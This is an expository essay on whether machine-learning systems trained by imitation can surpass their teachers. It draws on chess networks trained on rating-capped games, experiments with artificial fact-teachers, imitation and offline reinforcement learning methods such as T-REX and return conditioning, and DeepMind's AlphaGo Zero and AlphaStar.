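A majority vote removes only the mistakes that most teachers don't share. If 101 teachers each answer two-choice questions correctly 62% of the time, and their errors are independent, about 63 of them are right on a typical question and the majority is right about 99% of the time.

Now suppose the teachers share a misconception. Each is right 80% of the time on 70% of the questions, but only 20% of the time on the 30% that the misconception affects. The average teacher still scores 62%, because 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.62. The majority is almost always right on the first set of questions and almost always wrong on the second, so the vote's accuracy levels off near 70%. Adding another thousand teachers would not change that, though it would bring the independent group even closer to 100%.

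Voting can also lower accuracy. If the misconception covered 60% of the questions, the average teacher would be right 44% of the time and the vote only about 40%. Similarly, sampling chess moves at a low temperature removes rare brilliant moves along with rare blunders.

An evaluator can tell the two original groups apart by how often their teachers agree, but not by their accuracy. Two randomly chosen teachers give the same answer to 53% of questions when their errors are independent, and to 68% when they share the misconception. An evaluator who knows the average accuracy can infer from the extra agreement that the teachers share errors, but not on which questions.

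Real chess players share some errors too. The evidence comes from Maia, a family of networks that predict human moves. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg's team trained nine of them, each on Lichess games between players in one band of 100 rating points, from the 1100s to the 1900s. Unlike the capped models, these networks are given the board position. According to *Introducing Maia, a human-like neural network chess engine*, each network plays above its training level because it behaves like a committee whose members' odd mistakes tend to average out.

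The committee still makes some of its members' mistakes. When a person makes a terrible blunder, such as giving away the queen, Maia predicts that exact blunder more than 25% of the time. A network that predicts a blunder as the most likely move will also play it at a low temperature. Anderson and colleagues show a position in which the tempting move b6 is wrong, and the networks predict that players stop choosing it only at a rating of about 1500. A vote among 1100-rated players would therefore probably choose b6, no matter how many of them voted.

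### Why the gain vanished at 1500

Zhang and colleagues attribute the 1500-capped model's failure to a lack of variety. They suggest that a player rated 1000 resembles a player rated 1500 who makes random slips, but that the same relationship doesn't hold between players rated 1500 and 2000. The two-answer example shows how this could produce the result. If better teachers keep the misconception but slip less, answering 90% of one kind of question correctly and 10% of the other, their average rises from 62% to 66%. The vote stays near 70%, so the gain falls from 8 points to 4.

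To check this, they measured how varied the players' moves were in positions that occurred more than 100 times in a sample of a million games. Their measure is normalised entropy, which is 0 if everyone plays the same move and 1 if all legal moves are equally common:

$$H = \frac{-\sum_y p(y)\log_2 p(y)}{\log_2 |\mathcal{Y}|}$$

Here *p*(*y*) is the share of players who chose move *y*, and |𝒴| is the number of legal moves. If players split evenly between two moves out of 32, *H* is 0.2. Average entropy was highest in the games capped at 1000, lower at 1300 and lowest at 1500, as it should be if the explanation is correct.

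This evidence is weaker than it looks. The vote depends on how varied the players' errors are, but entropy measures the variety of all their moves, so two equally good openings raise it without giving the vote anything to correct. Positions that occur more than 100 times also come mostly from openings and endgames, where stronger players may have learned the same moves. Players also make fewer mistakes of any kind as they improve, so skill and variety change together. Zhang and colleagues' separate test with five artificial teachers has the same problem, because the setting that made the teachers more varied also made each one less accurate.

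The other explanation is that the models were too small, and too limited by playing without a board, to get much beyond 1500 whichever teacher they had. This explains equally well why three models with different teachers finished at about the same level.

An experiment could separate the explanations by keeping the 1500-capped games and changing the model. If larger models that see the board rose clearly above 1500, the original model was the limit. If they levelled off near 1500, the limit was in the games. The reverse experiment would keep the model and change the games, using two sets with the same average rating, one from players whose mistakes coincide and one from players whose mistakes differ. An easier check, which needs no model, would use an engine to compare the most popular move with the average move in each rating band, in positions that hundreds of players have faced.

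The Maia networks come close to the first experiment, since they see the board. They play as bots on Lichess, where their pages show a rapid rating of about 1510 for the 1100 network, around 310 points above the top of its teachers' band. The 1500 network is rated about 1660, 60 points above the top of its band. The 1900 network is rated 1750 to 1760, some 240 points below the top of its band and well below even its weakest teachers. Blitz ratings show a similar pattern, at about 1460 for the 1100 network and 1610 for the 1900 network. These are undated snapshots, and human opponents may learn to exploit the bots, so the exact gaps mean little. But here too the gain shrinks as the teachers get stronger, so playing without a board can't be the whole reason.

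A network that plays far below its teachers has probably failed to learn something they do. This may be calculation. A 1900-rated player looks several moves ahead, while the Maia Chess instructions tell users to switch search off, so the network has to choose a move without trying out continuations. But some networks reach grandmaster strength without search when they learn from a strong engine's judgements, as Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) note in *Chessformer*.

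Monroe and colleagues' results show how large a handicap it is to play without a board. Their network Maia-3, which predicts human moves from the board, gets 55.4% of them right with 5 million parameters. An older model called Allie, which reads the list of moves instead, needs 355 million parameters to reach 55.7%. The largest Maia-3, with 79 million parameters, reaches 57.1%, the best result so far. Nobody seems to have trained such a network on capped games and measured how well it plays, although that would now be fairly easy.

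In *Mixture of Masters* (2026), Frisoni, Molfetta and colleagues took the three capped models and a fourth model of the same size that reads games in the same way but learned from Lichess games without a rating cap. They then trained copies of each model further on individual grandmasters' games. The copies that started from the uncapped model played clearly better, so 1500 is not a fixed maximum for this kind of model, and its playing strength depends partly on the games it learns from.

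Yet the grandmaster models played far below grandmaster level. The games they learned from had an average rating of 2817. The best model scored 65.6% against Stockfish's lowest level, officially rated about 1320. By the Elo formula, that puts the model near 1430, almost 1400 points below the average for its training games. The two rating scales aren't identical, and some of the grandmasters had only about 1,200 games in the collection, but neither fact explains a gap of that size. The models are weak partly because they lose track of the board. When Frisoni and colleagues prevented the five best grandmaster models from making illegal moves, their average score rose from 64.1% to 77.1%, a gain of about 110 rating points.

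Frisoni and colleagues also warn against comparing ratings between studies. Their review of earlier work lists the uncapped model's family at about 1300, while Zhang and colleagues' 1000-capped model got about 1500. The two studies used different opponents and rating methods, so this gap doesn't show that a model learns better chess from weaker players. In Frisoni and colleagues' own test, the uncapped model was the better starting point.

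Stronger players' moves are barely easier to predict than weaker players' moves, which also counts against the variety explanation. If stronger players were much more alike, their moves should be much easier to predict. *Maia-2* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2024) trained one network for players of all levels and tested it on three groups of increasing skill. The network predicted 51.7% of moves in the lowest group, 54.2% in the middle group and 53.9% in the highest.

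The model's limits therefore probably explain much of why the gain vanished at 1500, and shared errors may explain the rest. A forecaster shouldn't treat 1500 as the most that anyone could extract from those games.

### Combining what different teachers know

Voting assumes that all teachers face the same questions. Abreu and colleagues drop that assumption and distinguish three ways to exceed the best teacher. The first, denoising, is the vote, and it requires teachers whose errors differ. The second, skill selection, means answering each question as the teacher who knows the subject would, and it requires teachers who write mostly about what they know. The third, skill generalisation, means combining what several teachers know to answer questions that none of them could answer. It requires knowledge that fits together and enough examples of combining it.

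They tested all three on an invented world of about 25,000 people, places and things, connected by 54,500 facts such as who governs a country. The names were fictional, so the models couldn't have learned the facts beforehand. Artificial teachers, each with its own true and false beliefs, wrote short paragraphs about this world, and a language model learned from the paragraphs.

The vote succeeded in the denoising test because the teachers' errors were scattered, even though each of the 100 teachers knew only a fifth of the facts. On each question, about 20 teachers gave the correct answer, while the other 80 spread their votes over many wrong ones. With only two possible answers, as in the earlier example, all 80 would choose the same wrong answer and the vote would fail. Unlike the chess study, this experiment separates variety from skill, since Abreu and colleagues held each teacher's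 accuracy fixed and found that overall accuracy rose with the number of teachers.

In the skill-selection experiment, the facts were divided into 5,000 topics, and each teacher had different strengths. The setting α controlled how strictly teachers kept to what they knew. At α = 1, a teacher who knew nothing about a topic never wrote about it. At α = 0.8, the same teacher attempted a fifth of the facts that came up on that topic and got them all wrong. With enough teachers and a high α, the model's accuracy was nearly perfect, even when each teacher knew only 1% of the facts.

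Selection works even at temperature 1, because the teachers no longer have equal shares of the data on every question. Suppose a lawyer answers 90% of legal questions correctly and 50% of questions about cryptography, and a cryptographer does the reverse. Each scores 70% on a mixed exam. If each wrote 90% of the text on their own subject, an imitator scores 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 86%. If they wrote equal amounts on both subjects, it scores 70% and gains nothing. For two teachers *a* and *b*, Abreu and colleagues prove that a gain requires

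$$\mathbb{E}\big[(r_a - r_b)(g_a - g_b)\big] > 0$$

where *r* is a teacher's expected score on a question and *g* is the teacher's share of the text on that question. In words, whoever is better on a question must tend to write more about it. This is necessary but not sufficient. A teacher who is worse at everything can still lower the imitator's score, even if that teacher writes less where the gap is widest.

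Real authors often don't meet this condition. Many people write confidently about subjects they don't understand, and a popular misconception may appear on more pages than its correction. The number of pages on a subject is therefore a weak predictor of whether selection will work.

The generalisation test used questions that take two facts to answer, such as which award the screenwriter of a certain film received. One teacher knew who wrote the film and another knew about the award, but no teacher knew both. The billion-parameter model recalled the single facts almost perfectly. Its training data also included 80,000 two-fact statements in which one teacher knew both facts. On new questions that required combining facts from different teachers, the model got 34% right, compared with 20% for guessing the most common answer of the right type. Adding more varied wording raised the model's score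 to 37%.

Abreu and colleagues predict that a learner biased towards the simplest solution will combine facts instead of memorising combinations once the two-fact examples outnumber the single facts by enough to offset the added complexity of combining. With 80,000 examples and 54,500 single facts, this condition was probably met, but the model still failed on two thirds of the questions. A real network's bias towards simple solutions seems to be much weaker than the theory assumes.

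Accuracy rose above 60% when the model could write down the intermediate answer, such as the screenwriter's name, before giving the final one. Abreu and colleagues point out that writing the intermediate answer turns generalisation into selection, because each step then requires a fact that some teacher knows.

### Where each gain stops

Denoising has the tightest bound. It can't take a model beyond the level of a vote among the players, which depends on how often the most popular choice is the right one. More games from the same kind of players bring a model closer to that level, but raising it would require a different kind of player.

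Selection can at most match the best available teacher on each question, which is the threshold in Cunningham's super-strong standard. That can be far above any individual teacher's overall performance, as with the teachers who each knew 1% of the facts. But if every teacher is wrong about something, there is no correct answer to select.

Generalisation is harder to bound. The invented world has a finite number of two-fact questions, so a perfect learner would eventually run out. In mathematics, a learner can combine known results without end, and the demonstrations don't fix a level at which this must stop. The limit in Abreu and colleagues' experiments was reliability. A model that fails on many two-step questions will presumably fail on more ten-step ones, and imitation provides no signal about which chains of steps went wrong. Generalisation could therefore go far beyond the teachers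 in principle, but these experiments provide no evidence of open-ended improvement.

Abreu and colleagues say their framework does not cover "skill discovery". All the facts in their tests came from some teacher, including the ones the model had to combine. If a system found a fact or technique that wasn't in the data in any form, none of their three mechanisms would describe what it did.

These bounds apply to what an imitator does, but it may have learned more than its behaviour shows. Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Playing Dumb*, studied this in Maia-2, a chess network that predicts a player's move given the player's rating. They collected more than a million positions in which the network blunders when set to a low rating and finds the best move when set to a high one. They then trained simple classifiers to detect 172 chess concepts, such as a threat to a piece, from the network's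 internal state. The classifiers' accuracy was about 96% and hardly changed with the rating.

Jiao and colleagues then retrained only the network's last layer, 8.2% of its parameters, to pick the best move. At the lowest ratings, its accuracy on new positions of this kind rose from 14.4% to 82.8%. The network had evidently kept most of the information needed to find the better move while imitating weak players. But Maia-2 had also learned from strong players, and the retraining supplied the best moves. Repeating the test on a model trained only on weak players' games would show whether such a model learns better chess than it plays, but nobody has done this yet.

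## Flawed demonstrations with a signal of quality

The chess imitators had no indication of which moves were good, but systems in robotics and simulated control tasks often get some information about the quality of their demonstrations. A person may rank the demonstrations from worst to best, or a simulator may record a score for each one. With that information, a system can sometimes avoid even a mistake that all its teachers make, which a majority vote would keep. Control tasks can also run for hundreds of steps, and plain copying tends to fall further behind the teacher as tasks get longer.

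### Why copying falls behind on long tasks

Suppose a robot copies its teacher and makes a mistake on one step in a thousand while it stays in situations the teacher demonstrated. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) uses the worst case to explain how errors build up. In that case, the first mistake leads the robot into unfamiliar situations, and it never recovers. If ε is the chance of an error on each step, the first error comes at step *t* with probability ε(1−ε)^(*t*−1), and it spoils that step and all later ones. On average, this robot loses about 4.9 steps of a 100-step task and 18.8 steps of a 200-step task, so doubling the length nearly quadruples the loss.

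Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, derived the general limit, which grows with the square of the task's length. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, write it as

$$J(\hat\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\varepsilon$$

where *J* is the total expected cost of a task with *T* steps, each costing at most 1, π* is the teacher and $\hat\pi$ is the copy. They point out that in some tasks the loss really does grow this fast.

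Their remedy, DAgger, lets the copy act and asks the teacher what to do in the situations the copy reaches. It then adds the answers to the training data and repeats the process. If the teacher could recover from any single mistake with little loss in performance, the copy's shortfall relative to the teacher grows only in proportion to the task's length. But the teacher has to stay available, and training still rewards the copy only for doing what the teacher would do.

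*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* shows that a model's shortfall behind its teacher need not grow quadratically with task length. If the teacher is deterministic and the model uses one network for every step, trained with logarithmic loss, the shortfall grows at most linearly. If the total reward available also stays fixed as the task gets longer, the shortfall need not grow at all. Experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game agreed with this.

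Robots can do worse than either result suggests, because their commands are continuous quantities such as forces. According to *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025), a simple copy's errors can then grow exponentially with the task's length, even in systems that look easy to control. Copying avoids this if the demonstrations are spread out enough. Still, these results guarantee at most that the copy will match its teacher.

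### Learning a reward from rankings

An early way of passing the teacher was to work out what the demonstrations were trying to achieve, and then pursue that directly. Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, did this with a method called T-REX. For each of eight Atari games they recorded 12 demonstrations by an RL agent at different stages of its training and ranked them by the true score. T-REX then had two steps:

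1. A network learned to give every screen a reward, so that clips from better demonstrations received higher totals. The researchers hid the score and the number of lives.
2. A new agent played the game and learned by RL to maximise this reward. It never received the true score.

If clips *i* and *j* have total rewards $R_i$ and $R_j$, the network's probability that *j* is better is

$$P(j \text{ better than } i) = \frac{e^{R_j}}{e^{R_i}+e^{R_j}}$$

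For example, totals of 2 and 3 give 73%. Training adjusts the rewards to raise the probability of the ranking the network was given.

| Game | Best demonstration | T-REX | Copying the demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,336 | 568 |
| Breakout | 32 | 221 | 13 |
| Enduro | 84 | 587 | 8 |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 | 2,167 |
| Pong | −6 | −2 | −21 |
| Q*bert | 800 | 32,346 | 150 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747 | 0 |
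| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,033 | 88 |

T-REX beat the best demonstration in seven of eight games, and more than doubled that demonstration's score in four. Copying the demonstrations did worse than the average demonstration in all eight. The T-REX figures are flattering because each comes from the best of three training runs and because the demonstrations came from an agent that was still learning.

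A ranking of demonstrations can reveal a direction of improvement that continues past the best example, but several directions may fit the same ranking. If the better demonstrations also last longer, a reward for surviving ranks them just as well as a reward for scoring. Something like this happened in Pong, where the learned reward favoured long games without a decisive result. In Hero, the learned reward extrapolated badly and the agent scored nothing.

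The huge gain in Q*bert is odd because the learned reward tracked the true score poorly there too. The agent had found a way to score repeatedly by luring an enemy off the edge of the board, a trick that appeared in no demonstration. It probably found this partly by luck, so the size of the gain is weak evidence of how well T-REX had inferred the goal of the game.

T-REX also worked with imperfect rankings. In one simulated robot task, it tolerated errors in about 15% of the pairwise comparisons. When people ranked the Atari demonstrations from video, they got 63% to 88% of the pairs right, and T-REX still beat the best demonstration in five games. Brown and colleagues also tried recordings of novice human players. With correct rankings, T-REX clearly beat the best human demonstration in three games but not in Montezuma's Revenge or Ms Pacman.

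With this method, the quality of the demonstrations doesn't directly limit the agent's performance. The agent can improve as long as the learned reward and the true score rise together. Once the true score stops rising, further training raises only the learned reward.

### Joining good parts of different attempts

In offline reinforcement learning, a system learns from recorded attempts and their rewards without trying anything itself. It can still outperform every recorded attempt by "stitching", which *Graph-Assisted Stitching for Offline Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2025) defines as combining segments of different attempts into a path that the data doesn't contain.

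In the small invented grid below, a robot has to get from S to G, and each step costs one point.

| | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a1 | a2 | a3 | a4 | a5 |
| **S** | b2 | **C** | b4 | **G** |
| c1 | c2 | c3 | c4 | c5 |

Someone recorded two attempts, each six steps long:

- Attempt 1 goes straight to the centre and then makes a detour: S, b2, C, a3, a4, a5, G.
- Attempt 2 makes its detour first: S, c1, c2, c3, C, b4, G.

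Offline RL estimates the value of each recorded move, which is its immediate reward plus the value of the best recorded move from the next cell:

$$Q(s,a) = r + \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

The calculation works backwards from G, starting with the move from b4 to G, which is worth −1. At C, attempt 2's move to b4 is therefore worth −2, while attempt 1's move to a3 is worth −4, so C gets the better value, −2. Attempt 1's opening moves are scored using that value too, even though attempt 1 took a longer route from C. From S, the move to b2 is worth −4 and the move to c1 is worth −6. The robot goes S, b2, C, b4, G and finishes in four steps.

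A copier whose only input is its current cell would choose each of the two recorded moves half the time at S and at C. It would sometimes take four steps and sometimes eight, averaging six, the same average as the demonstrations.

The robot can learn only from the recorded moves. If a teleporter in c4 led straight to G, the robot couldn't learn about it, because neither attempt entered that cell. Guessing about untried actions is also risky. *Generalizing Beyond Suboptimality* (van Remmerden, Bukhsh and Zhang, 2025) gives the example of a factory job that could go to any of three machines. The data contains bad results for machines 1 and 2 and no results for machine 3, so an unconstrained learner rates machine 3 the best when it is the worst. A system that could try machine 3 would soon discover the error. Offline methods, which can't run such tests, usually add a penalty that lowers the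 estimated value of actions missing from the data, which keeps them close to what someone has tried.

The attempts also have to overlap. If the two paths in the grid shared no cell between S and G, there would be nowhere to switch from one to the other. *ASTRO* (2025) addresses this by using a learned model of how the environment behaves to generate artificial links between separate attempts. Improvement is then limited partly by the model's accuracy instead of by the data.

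Broad coverage in demonstrations can matter more than the demonstrator's skill. Van Remmerden and colleagues trained an offline system to schedule factory jobs, using schedules made by several simple rules, by a genetic algorithm (repeated variation and selection) and at random. The system matched or beat the methods that had produced its data, and it learned better from random schedules than from the genetic algorithm's stronger ones. The researchers attribute this to two unusual features of scheduling. Each step's reward measures exactly how much that step delays the finish, and every schedule has the same number of steps, however bad it is. Earlier studies of robotics and Atari games, where a random player often fails early, found that random data worked worst and noisy expert data worked best.

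### Asking for a higher score than any on record

A simpler idea is to train a model to predict actions from the situation and the score that followed, and then ask it for a high score. This is return conditioning, and its best-known example is the Decision Transformer of 2021. Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, show what such a model learns with unlimited data:

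$$\pi(a \mid s, g) = \beta(a \mid s)\,\frac{P(g \mid s, a)}{P(g \mid s)}$$

Here β(*a*|*s*) is how often the recorded attempts took action *a* in situation *s*, and *g* is the score still to come. The fraction raises the probability of actions that often preceded the requested score.

If no attempt achieved the requested score, the fraction is zero divided by zero. In the grid, both attempts from S took six steps, so asking for four at S matches no example. A network will still produce an answer, but the data doesn't determine it. The recorded totals don't help either, because both moves from S led to the same total. We have to break the attempts into individual moves to see that attempt 1's opening fits attempt 2's ending.

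Brandfonbrener and colleagues prove that the method can find the best behaviour if outcomes don't depend on chance and the data contains the best achievable score. When outcomes do depend on chance, the method can fail even when asked for a score that appears in the data. Suppose a safe action always scores 0.9, while a gamble scores 1 one time in ten and otherwise 0. Every attempt that scored 1 took the gamble, so a model asked for a score of 1 always gambles and averages 0.1.

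A method that relies on rare scores also needs a lot of data. Brandfonbrener and colleagues construct a task with no randomness in which the number of attempts needed grows roughly as 10 to the power of half the task's length, or about ten billion attempts for 20 steps. A method that estimates the value of individual moves needs only good coverage of the moves.

Return conditioning can still beat the average of its demonstrations. A player who averages 40 points may have scored 90 once, and a model that reliably repeats that performance plays better than that player. The best recorded attempt is then the most one can reliably expect, provided it owed little to luck. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still treats weak stitching as the central limitation of the Decision Transformer, but *Closing the Gap between TD Learning and Supervised Learning with $Q$-Conditioned Maximization* (2025)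 reports that some newer variants stitch competitively, often by adding a model of the environment or the kind of backward calculation used in the grid.

### Demonstrators of mixed skill

Real datasets often come from many people whose skill nobody has measured. In *Imitating the Imperfect*, Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026) test whether a system can work out the skill levels itself. They used four simulated robot tasks and six artificial demonstrators, each supplying 5,000 recorded actions. Every demonstrator's data mixed actions from the same two policies (rules for choosing actions), one fully trained and the other an early, weak version of it. The fully trained policy supplied 10% to 90% of a demonstrator's actions in one test and 5% to 15% in the other.

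A network first learns to predict which demonstrator produced each action. Good actions come more often from skilled demonstrators, so the network's predictions separate the actions into two groups and show each demonstrator's share of both. The predictions don't show which group is good, so an expert checks five examples. An agent then practises in the simulator without ever receiving the true score. It earns a reward for actions that resemble the good group, while the network that assigns the rewards continues to train.

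In Ant, a task in which a four-legged robot must run forward, the agent scored 6,085 in the first test and 5,932 in the second, while the data averaged 4,016 and 1,816. Exceeding the best demonstrator is a harder standard, but it can be roughly checked from Pan and colleagues' figures. Each data average equals the two policies' scores weighted by their shares of the data, so the best demonstrator's score can be calculated from the averages and shares.

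| Task | Fully trained policy | Best demonstrator, 90% good | Agent | Best demonstrator, 15% good | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 6,766 | 6,216 | 6,085 | 2,091 | 5,932 |
| HalfCheetah | 15,948 | 14,756 | 8,751 | 5,818 | 7,335 |
| Swimmer | 340 | 310 | 305 | 86 | 195 |
| Walker2d | 5,639 | 5,130 | 3,959 | 1,317 | 2,962 |

The agent didn't beat the best demonstrator in any task when the data included one who was 90% good. When the best was only 15% good, the agent beat it in all four tasks and nearly tripled its score in Ant. It never reached the performance of the fully trained policy. The agent's reward measures how closely its actions resemble that policy's, so training doesn't push it towards better actions. Its lead over the demonstrators was largest where the good policy was most obscured in their demonstrations, so the size of that lead is a poor reason to expect further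 improvement.

The method needs a rough estimate of what share of all the actions is good, and the researchers gave it the true share, which a real user could not do. In the second test in Ant, setting the share at 20% instead of the true 10% cut the score from 5,932 to 1,757. The six demonstrators also shared a single weak policy, whereas real demonstrators would have many different weaknesses.

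### Permission to try new actions

T-REX and the agent built by Pan and colleagues can both try actions that no teacher took, but they judge the results by a reward learned from the demonstrations. An agent that also has the true score can use it to correct its teachers' mistakes. In *Going Beyond Expert Performance via Deep Implicit Imitation Reinforcement Learning*, Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025) give their agent this score and recordings of a mediocre expert's play. The recordings show how the game changed from moment to moment but not which buttons the expert pressed.

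The agent infers the missing actions from its own play. When one of its moves changes the game in nearly the same way as a recorded step, it takes that move as its best guess at the expert's action. During training, it weighs the expert's choice against its own, using its current estimates of the score each will bring. In Space Invaders, the expert's influence rose for the first 1.5 million steps, held steady for about a million, and fell almost to zero by the end of training at 5 million.

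The expert in that game scored 95. The agent scored 115 after training with 15,000 recorded steps, 170 with 30,000, and 186 with 100,000. In the three games where the researchers compared it with methods that only imitate, none of those methods beat the expert, but the agent did by a wide margin.

This expert was a set of RL agents whose training the researchers had stopped early. They chose a level that ordinary RL could pass with longer training, so beating the expert is a modest result. A fairer comparison is with the same RL method given the same amount of training but no demonstrations. The agent with demonstrations scored 24% to 130% higher in four of five games and about the same in the fifth, Freeway, which is easy to learn. The demonstrations made learning faster, but the experiment doesn't show that they raised the level RL would eventually reach.

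Demonstrations can help even when the agent can't make the expert's moves. In one maze, the expert moved a ball horizontally and vertically, but the agent could only push it diagonally. An extended version of the method looked for the agent's own paths that rejoined the expert's route. It scored 0.95, against 0.83 for ordinary RL.

In Space Invaders, the last 70,000 recorded steps added only 16 points, so more recordings of the same expert would probably add little. But the agent was still well short of the highest possible score when training ended. The expert's influence was almost gone by then, so any further gain would have to come from the agent's own play and the game's score.

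## What game-playing systems show

DeepMind's Go programs relied on their own play far more than the Space Invaders agent did. Go is a board game in which two players place stones to surround territory. A game lasts around 150 moves, with about 250 choices at each, so there are far too many possible games for any program to examine them all.

DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the top professional Lee Sedol four games to one in March 2016. *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later* (Dean, 2026) describes how a network in the system first learned to imitate about 30 million moves by strong players on an online server. On its own, this network won 11% of its games against Pachi, an older program that rarely beat the strongest amateurs. The network then played over a million games against earlier versions of itself, and training made its choices more likely after a win and less likely after a loss. After this training,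 it won 85% of its games against Pachi, a gain of about 660 points by the Elo formula, with no new demonstrations.

In its matches, AlphaGo also used search, trying out possible continuations before choosing a move. The imitation network suggested moves, and a second network, trained on the results of self-play games, estimated who would win from the resulting positions. In the second game against Lee, this process chose a move that commentators almost unanimously said no human would play. The imitation network estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance that a human would play it. A vote among human players would never have picked the move, and sampling from the imitation network at temperature 1 would have produced it about once in 10,000 tries, without identifying it as good. AlphaGo could identify it because it could evaluate the positions that followed.

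### How AlphaGo Zero trained itself

AlphaGo Zero, from 2017, used no human games at all. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe a single network that takes in the board and the recent moves. It gives a probability for every possible move and an estimate of who will win. The network starts with random settings, so its first games are nonsense. Training then repeats five steps:

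1. The network proposes moves by assigning them probabilities.
2. A search explores 1,600 continuations from the current position, which takes about 0.4 seconds. At each point it follows the move with the highest sum of two numbers: the average evaluation of the positions that move has led to so far, and a bonus for moves that the network likes but the search has rarely tried.
3. The program plays a move that the search visited often, and continues like this to the end of the game, where the rules determine the winner.
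4. Training adjusts the network so that its probabilities come closer to the search's visit shares and its estimates come closer to the actual result.
5. After every 1,000 training steps, the new network plays 400 games against the best one so far. If it wins more than 55%, it takes over the production of games. Two equally strong networks would give such a result only about 2% of the time.

Apart from a small term that discourages extreme settings, the quantity that step 4 makes as small as possible is

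$$l = (z - v)^2 - \sum_a \pi(a)\log p(a)$$

Here *z* is the result of the game (1 or −1), *v* is the network's estimate of it, π(*a*) is the share of the search's visits that went to move *a*, and *p*(*a*) is the network's probability for that move. The second part is the usual imitation penalty, with the search's visit shares in place of a human's move. AlphaGo Zero's network therefore also learns by imitation, but the search it imitates improves during training.

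Suppose the network gives move A a probability of 70% and move B 20%, but A loses a large group of stones two moves later. The search reaches the positions where the loss is obvious, A's average evaluation falls, and B ends up with 1,200 of the 1,600 visits. Training then moves the network's probability for B from 20% towards 75%, B's share of the visits. In similar positions, the search now starts with B and can use its visits to look further ahead.

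The search can correct the network because positions late in a fight are usually easier to judge than positions before it, and at the end of the game the rules give the exact result. Earlier versions of AlphaGo also searched. Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Learns to Learn Entirely on Its Own* explains that the new program was different because it kept the outcome of each search and learned from it.

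The network never caught up with its teacher, the search. After 40 days of training, it had an Elo rating of 3,055 when it played its most probable move without searching, and 5,185 with search. Part of the gap arose because the rated games allowed 5 seconds of search per move, much more than in training. But an imitator can keep getting stronger without ever matching its teacher, as long as its improvement also makes the teacher stronger.

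### Human games against self-play

To compare the two sources of data, Silver and colleagues trained a second network with the same architecture to predict moves in human games. It predicted 60.4% of them correctly, a record at the time. This network was the stronger player at first, and it remained better at predicting professionals' moves and the results of their games. But the self-taught player beat it within the first 24 hours of training.

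How accurately a system predicts its demonstrators' moves can be a misleading measure of its skill, especially once it has found better moves. AlphaGo Zero discovered several of the standard corner sequences that professionals play, but later favored variations that nobody had known. It also learned ladders late, although human beginners learn this capturing pattern almost at once.

Satinder Singh, a computer scientist who was not involved, told Quanta Magazine that when you learn by imitation, "the best you can do is learn to imitate humans." That is too strong as a general rule, since the chess model trained on players rated below 1000 outperformed all of them. The Go experiment supports only the narrower claim that learning from self-play went further than learning from this set of human games. Self-play also required extra computation to generate 4.9 million new games in three days, whereas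 imitation used existing games.

After those three days, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol. This is the paper's most famous result, but it is weaker evidence about human data than the smaller test, because the two programs also had different networks. Silver and colleagues measured the effect of network design by training old and new designs on the same self-play games. A newer type of network added over 600 Elo points, and combining the move and value networks into one added around 600 more. The new design alone might therefore have produced a lopsided score.

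They later trained a larger network for 40 days and held a tournament between the versions.

| Program | Human games in training | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, network without search | No | 3,055 |
| AlphaGo Fan (beat the European champion, 2015) | Yes | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Lee (beat Lee Sedol, 2016) | Yes | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master (beat top professionals 60–0 online, 2017) | Yes | 4,858 |
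| AlphaGo Zero | No | 5,185 |

Master is the most informative comparison because it used the same network design, learning algorithm and type of search as Zero but began by imitating human games. Its 60–0 record shows that starting from human demonstrations does not keep a system near human level if it then trains by self-play. Zero beat Master 89–11 in a separate match, close to the 87% win rate their ratings predict.

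That margin may not be a lasting effect of learning from people first, because Master also kept hand-designed descriptions of the board and a method of estimating results by playing out fast simulated games. Either could have held it back. A clean test would train two copies of Zero for the same time, differing only in whether they start from random settings or from a network that imitates people. Zero's win shows that human games were unnecessary for reaching that level, but it does not show whether they did any permanent harm.

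### AlphaStar and the value of varied demonstrations

Human data mattered far more in StarCraft II, a video game in which players build an economy and an army in real time without seeing everything the opponent does. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, by Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, describes the two stages of AlphaStar's training. AlphaStar first learned to imitate people from 971,000 recorded games by players in the top 22%. This gave it an average rating of 3,699 on the game's official scale, above 84% of human players. Reinforcement learning in a league of competing agents then raised its ratings to 6,275, 6,048 and 5,835 with the game's three races, above 99.8% of players.

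The league addressed a weakness of simple self-play. In StarCraft, strategy A may beat B and B may beat C while C beats A, so an agent that trains only against its latest self can keep cycling through the same strategies. AlphaStar's main agents therefore also played against past versions, giving priority to those they found hardest to beat. Other agents, called exploiters, trained to find weaknesses in the main agents or in the whole league. The league created almost 900 players over 44 days.

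Vinyals and colleagues also ran smaller experiments, on one map with one pairing of races, to find out what the human games contributed. The ratings below are on a separate Elo scale.

| Training | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning without human data | 149 |
| Imitation only | 936 |
| Reinforcement learning that starts from imitation | 1,020 |
| The same, with a penalty for drifting away from human play | 1,400 |
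| The same, with added rewards for following human strategies | 1,540 |

Without human data, the agent learned very little in the training time allowed. When imitation was used only as a starting point, reinforcement learning added just 84 points to what imitation had achieved. Most of the gain required human games to keep influencing the agent during reinforcement learning.

Human games help because they guide exploration. Suppose an agent has learned to fight with ground units. Building aircraft would be worthwhile only if the agent also used them well, which takes a precise sequence of actions over thousands of steps. Random changes will almost never produce that sequence, and every partial attempt makes the agent play worse. Human games contain many complete strategies of this kind, so they keep the agent trying options it would otherwise drop. For exploration, the variety of the demonstrations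 may matter more than the players' skill.

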